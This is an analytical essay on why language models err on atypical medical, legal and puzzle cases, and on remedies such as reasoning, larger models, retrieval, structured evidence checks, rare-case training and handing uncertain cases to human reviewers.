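Some errors do seem peculiar to models, and they tend to involve facts too obvious for anyone to write down. For example, o1 chose to measure a patient's blood pressure on the forehead, a mistake that takes no medical training to avoid. In Li and colleagues' paired errands, people almost always respected a real constraint, while GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time when an object had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash.

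These tests use items chosen because people find them easy, which guarantees that people will do well. Judging doctors only on patients whom doctors had already misdiagnosed would create the opposite bias, making the doctors look worse than they are. Such tests can show that errors of this kind exist, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

Individual examples also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.1 did not repeat o1's mistake about the forehead. Shidara and colleagues report that it identified the reading as unreliable and based its treatment on the patient's condition instead.

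The people who took the riddle test also had less to unlearn than the models. They solved only half of the original riddles, so many of them probably didn't know the trick that misled the models. Luchins's subjects had just practiced the long method for the water jars, and many did get stuck on it. A better human comparison for a model that can recite a riddle would be people who know it by heart. If they also gave the old answer to the new question, the error would come from knowing the riddle well, not from being a language model.

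### When a second opinion repeats the error

Even if a model makes no more mistakes than a doctor, its mistakes may be harder to catch. Suppose two doctors each miss 20% of heart attacks without chest pain. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of these heart attacks, so a second opinion will catch most of the errors. If two copies of a model miss the same patients, both will miss 20%, and a second opinion will catch none of the errors. Real doctors' mistakes partly overlap, since they learn from similar textbooks and may read the same misleading note in a patient's file.

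M-ARC gives a rough idea of the difference. At least three of the five physicians were right on 80 of the 100 questions, so a majority vote would have scored well above their average. A majority vote over a model's repeated answers does not always help in this way. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently wrong on five of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, and voting would not have corrected those.

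GPT-4.1 was even more uniform in the car accident case, applying the wrong law in every run under Wyoming's rule. Only three of the 13 judges made that mistake, so someone who asked several would probably have heard the right answer from most of them.

Asking a different company's model should help more, but evidence suggests that separate systems overlook some of the same things. All seven systems in ClinEdge failed on the same 11 of its 32 cases. Without physicians' answers to those cases, it is unclear whether seven doctors would have shared fewer failures.

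In MAI-DxO, one model plays all five colleagues, so they are closer to copies than to independent doctors. Among them, one ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. This third role can help when the model has learned about a disease but has not included it among the possible diagnoses, as probably happened with GPT-5 and scurvy. If the model has never learned about the disease, all five roles lack that knowledge.

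## What narrows the gap?

Most remedies address either missing knowledge or an overweighted default answer, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. A model that has never learned about scurvy needs more knowledge to diagnose it, but GPT-5 had almost certainly learned about it and needed to give the bleeding gums more weight.

A remedy can also raise accuracy without narrowing the gap. If a model goes from 90% to 96% on canonical cases and from 50% to 56% on atypical ones, the gap is still 40 points.

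### Reasoning before answering

Writing out intermediate steps should help mostly when a model gives too much weight to a default answer, since it can then check that answer against the case. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests of ciphers and similar tasks on an early version of o1. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of other words and 3% at forming one from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

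The effect of answer probability was more persistent. o1 decoded 92% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was among the least probable. GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13%. Both scores rose a great deal, but the gap between them grew from 38 points to 45.

A small bias at each step could explain this. If o1 slips toward a more ordinary word on 1.5% of the letters in a 50-letter message, it will get the whole message right only 47% of the time (0.985<sup>50</sup>).

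Frequency also still affected o1 on some tasks where its scores were near-perfect. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was improbable. It used far more tokens to form words from second letters than from first letters, although it was almost always right on both.

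McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's training on text may bias the steps it writes, its choice between lines of reasoning, or both. As one remedy, they propose having the model run Python code. A program that shifts letters works equally well on likely and unlikely sentences.

Explicit instructions also help with rare ciphers. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), giving models a written strategy raised accuracy most on the less common shifts. The researchers think it helped by explaining how to continue from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. The strategy also helped two weaker reasoning models, o3-mini at low effort and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. So some of the errors on rare shifts probably came from an incomplete procedure rather than a preference for ordinary sentences. But written steps don't guarantee equal accuracy. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that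 GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions whatever the shift, yet its accuracy still differed clearly between a shift of 3 and other shifts.

These models are all old, but a test from November 2026 suggests that much stronger reasoning models can still make the same kind of mistake. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, both at a very high reasoning setting. No earlier model in the test solved more than 4. The researchers conclude that both models failed by applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object.

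For mazes of the same length, adding a switch and a gate lowered progress scores by 0.57 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.38 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the earlier models. The earlier models made so little progress that their scores could not fall as far, so the larger drops don't show that stronger models have more trouble with the gate. The mazes also require a model to remember where it has been, so not every failure involves a default.

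In medicine, reasoning models improved greatly on M-ARC within a year but did badly on MedEinst, probably because reasoning helps most when a model can deduce the answer.

### What larger models know

Larger models store more facts, so they should do better when the problem is missing knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on facts such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on, grouped into seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. The gain was about 30 points at the fourth level, but only 7 at the easiest, where most models already did well, and 2 at the most obscure.

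This pattern is partly a result of the method, because Li assigned questions to most levels according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Newer open models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size, a finding that depends less on the method.

Reasoning did little to make up for a model's smaller size on these questions. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average and not at all at the most obscure level. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers about half of the facts that leading models store but can't recall directly. The two results need not conflict, because reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never stored. Some models also declined to answer more often when they reasoned, which lowered their scores.

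Closing the gap with size alone could require much larger models. In Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the database they used. They estimate that scoring 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (Their published formula, with rounded coefficients, gives about 33 trillion.) However, each score rests on only about ten references, and across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with how much scholars had written on the topic, so this pair is an extreme example for this model.

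Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why a small model can fail to learn a rare task even with unlimited training. They analyze a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features, which are patterns that help it with a task. The value of a feature is

$$\text{value}=\text{frequency of the task}\times\text{importance of the feature for that task},$$

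and the best strategy is to keep the most valuable features. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the best feature of the rare task is worth 0.05. A model with room for four features will learn nothing about the rare task. With room for five, it will learn the rare task's most important feature.

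In simulations, small models briefly picked up a rare task after each example but lost it as they trained on common tasks. Larger models kept enough of it to build on at the next example. Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, controlling how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

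Increasing model size helps less on problems that depend on choosing the right method. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests whether models can work out what a program would have done if something had been different. A model has to infer hidden facts from what happened, make the change, and predict the result. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 calculated more accurately but were no better at following these steps. On MedEinst, size also had no meaningful relation to how well models resisted the traps.

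### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Retrieval is another remedy for missing knowledge, and it takes fewer resources. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Smith and colleagues recommend it for the rarest topics, and Kandpal and colleagues had already found that models given the right Wikipedia paragraph did best on the facts that appeared in the fewest training documents.

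But someone had to choose that paragraph, and a search based on a patient's symptoms may not find the right one. Retrieval works best when the question names the rare thing it's about. For the woman whose heart attack causes only nausea and fatigue, a search for those symptoms will mostly return pages about stomach infections, pregnancy and drug side effects.

A model given the right text may still use it incorrectly. Lawyers often look up a jurisdiction's detailed rules in practice guides, manuals in which experts explain how to handle a particular kind of case there. In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide*, Doyle and Tucker (2024) gave models legal questions along with excerpts from these guides. The excerpts tended to help, but models still often failed straightforward questions that any lawyer could have answered with the same guide.

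Breaking the questions into smaller ones sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them much worse. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were not consistently better. Doyle and Tucker conclude that retrieval alone will not be enough for detailed local rules.

Interference could explain some of these failures, since a model can apply a more familiar rule instead of the one in its prompt, as GPT-4.1 may have done with Wyoming's. But models can also fail because the rules are long and complicated. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested five models on the standard US system for formatting legal citations, and they followed it fully 69 to 74% of the time. Adding the rules to Gemini's prompt raised its accuracy only to 77%.

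A model can also rely too heavily on a retrieved text. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. They supplied the laws, then altered details such as dates or the situations a law covers. The prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material, but the models had trouble telling it apart from useful sources, and larger models had more trouble. On medical questions, models reliably benefited from accurate sources.

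The comparison between law and medicine is uneven because the medical sources were passages that a language model had generated to help with exam questions, while the legal sources were the original documents, which are harder to use. Still, the results suggest that simply telling a model to rely more on its sources would do harm when a source is wrong, though it might help when an unfamiliar rule conflicts with the model's default.

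### Checking the evidence with ECR-Agent

Chen and colleagues designed ECR-Agent to resist the traps in MedEinst. It makes a language model work through a case in five steps:

1. The model lists likely diagnoses. In a separate pass, it records the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It links the findings to the candidate diseases, using stored profiles of those diseases.
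3. It searches medical sources for evidence that would distinguish the candidates, and notes which findings match each disease and which conflict with it.
4. For each candidate, it asks what else the patient should have if the diagnosis were right. If an expected finding isn't on the list, the model rereads the case. If the finding still doesn't turn up, the disease gets a penalty.
5. It scores each disease, then chooses a diagnosis by considering the scores, its first impression and similar cases it has solved before.

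The score of a disease is

$$\text{score}=w_m\times\text{matches}-w_c\times\text{conflicts}-w_s\times\text{missing findings},$$

where the three weights are settings that the researchers choose.

Recording the findings separately matters because a language model writes one word at a time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* points out that when a prompt requires the conclusion first, the model commits to an answer before writing any reasoning. The explanation can then only justify that answer.

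The table shows the results on MedEinst with Qwen3-32B. The last three columns give the model's answers to the trap when it had solved the control.

| | Control right | Both right | Trap: right diagnosis | Trap: control's diagnosis | Trap: a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 29% | 43.5% | 27% |
| With evidence checks | 55.5% | 19.9% | 36% | 38.3% | 26% |
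| With evidence checks and past cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 35% | 33.8% | 31% |

ECR-Agent doubled the share of pairs in which the model got both cases right, but mostly because the model solved many more controls. When it had solved the control, its chance of also solving the trap rose only from 29% to 35%. Past cases added 14 points to accuracy on the controls and nothing to that chance. They lowered the trap rate only because the model more often gave some third diagnosis. (Some of the newly solved controls may have harder traps, which would hide part of the improvement.)

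The past cases also came from the same database as the test, covered the same diseases, and included pairs made with the same editing procedure. GPT-5 corrected the system's mistakes on these cases for up to three rounds. The system could therefore have learned which facts the editing procedure tends to swap, as well as how to diagnose patients. The middle row better indicates how well the method would work elsewhere.

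Discussion between copies of a model is not enough by itself to narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues also tested two systems, MDAgent and DyLAN, in which several copies of Qwen3-32B work together. These systems solved 30% and 32% of the controls, fewer than a single copy did, and their trap rates were only 2 to 3 points lower.

ECR-Agent's penalty for missing findings could make some atypical cases harder. Suppose all three weights are 1. For the woman with nausea and fatigue, a heart attack matches both symptoms, but chest pain and arm pain are missing, so it scores 0. A stomach infection also matches both, and only diarrhea is missing, so it scores 1. The penalty helps when the patient lacks a finding expected for the default diagnosis, but it lowers the correct diagnosis's score when the presentation is atypical.

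Counting also gives a decisive detail the same weight as any other. A heavy smoker with crushing chest pain and an aching arm has three matches for a heart attack. Normal results on repeated troponin tests rule a heart attack out, but they count as only one conflict, so the score is still 2. The model can overrule the scores in the last step, but then it relies on the same judgment that the scores were supposed to improve.

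### Adding unusual cases to the training

Developers could also train a model on more examples of unusual cases, either by repeating the ones they have or by writing new ones. If the model lacks knowledge, this should help, as it did with the uncommon programming languages Gleam and MoonBit.

The simplified model of Huang and colleagues also shows a possible drawback of raising the rare task's share of the examples. If developers raise it from 5% to 20%, the task's best feature is worth 0.20 instead of 0.05. A model with room for only four features will then learn that feature and drop the common task's fourth, while a larger model could keep both.

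Another approach is to store rare knowledge separately, so that it doesn't compete with common knowledge for the same space. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) trained small language models together with large banks of extra parameters for uncommon knowledge. These models matched ordinary ones with twice as many parameters.

It is less clear how to train a model out of an overweighted default. Worked examples may teach it only to imitate how they look. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, models trained on worked solutions followed the right steps much less often on harder, less familiar problems. They tended to go back to shortcuts that skipped the difficult step of inferring the hidden facts.

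Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer rather than for copying a solution, so it might teach more flexible habits. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of o1's advantage came from the training.

The riddle experiment suggests that training can narrow the gap even without extended reasoning. All nine models had their reasoning modes off, yet Fascendini and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually didn't treat the altered riddle as a trick question when it had no trick. Every other model did in more than a third of its answers. The experiment doesn't show what was different about Gemini's training.

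### The cost of finding more rare diseases

Training a model on many rare diseases may lead it to diagnose them too often. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with certain symptoms has a rare disease. Before this training, the model recognizes half of the patients who have the disease and wrongly diagnoses it in 0.1% of the others. Afterward, it recognizes 90% but wrongly diagnoses the disease in 3% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 such patients.

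| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model recognizes | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 2,997 |
| Chance that a diagnosis of the disease is right | 33% | 3% |

On a test with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, accuracy would rise from about 75% to 93.5%. In the clinic, though, each additional patient the model recognizes comes with about 72 additional false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and a cheap blood test can confirm or rule it out, but it could do far more harm than good if the next step is surgery.

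Developers can correct for this if they know how common the disease was in training:

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{model's odds}\times\frac{\text{real prior odds}}{\text{prior odds in training}}$$

Suppose that half of the patients in training had the disease, and the model gives a new patient a 90% chance of having it, or odds of 9 to 1. The real prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This correction works only if the model's probabilities are reliable and reflect the proportions in its training data, which is hard to know for a chatbot trained on many different sources.

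Instructions can overcorrect too, like the prompt that led Claude Opus 4.6 to accept many unqualified applicants under the spacecraft rules.

### Handing the case to a person

A model could pass the questions it is unsure about to a person. How sure it should be before answering depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and handing the case over scores zero, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, that threshold is 80%.

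If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, declining to answer can only lower a score. Li's test of obscure facts was scored this way, and accuracy fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model probably scored lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew less. A small penalty for wrong answers largely restored the expected order, with newer versions of Claude Opus above older ones.

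Having a human expert review the cases a model is least certain about depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 30 atypical patients, and a doctor reviews the 10% of all patients it is least certain about. If the model's uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the doctor will see only about three of those 30 patients. If the model is usually less certain when it is wrong, the doctor could see most of them.

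Disagreement between a model's repeated answers was a fairly good guide to its mistakes on M-ARC, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the spacecraft rules. A strong default would produce this kind of error.

Models don't reliably admit missing knowledge either. Badhe and colleagues say models often answer questions about rare topics with fluent but false statements, and cite evidence that heavy training on instructions can make their confidence in uncommon facts less accurate. According to *Nudgeability* (2026), reasoning models follow signals of confidence without tracking their own competence. If so, a confident remark in a patient's notes might change how certain a model sounds without making it more likely to be right.

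A clinic could instead flag patients who don't fit the usual profile of the disease that the model has diagnosed. This would catch some mistakes, but it would miss the woman with the painless heart attack, because her symptoms fit a stomach infection well enough. She would benefit from a rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on how typical she seems, such as a troponin test for every patient whose risk of a heart attack is above some small threshold.
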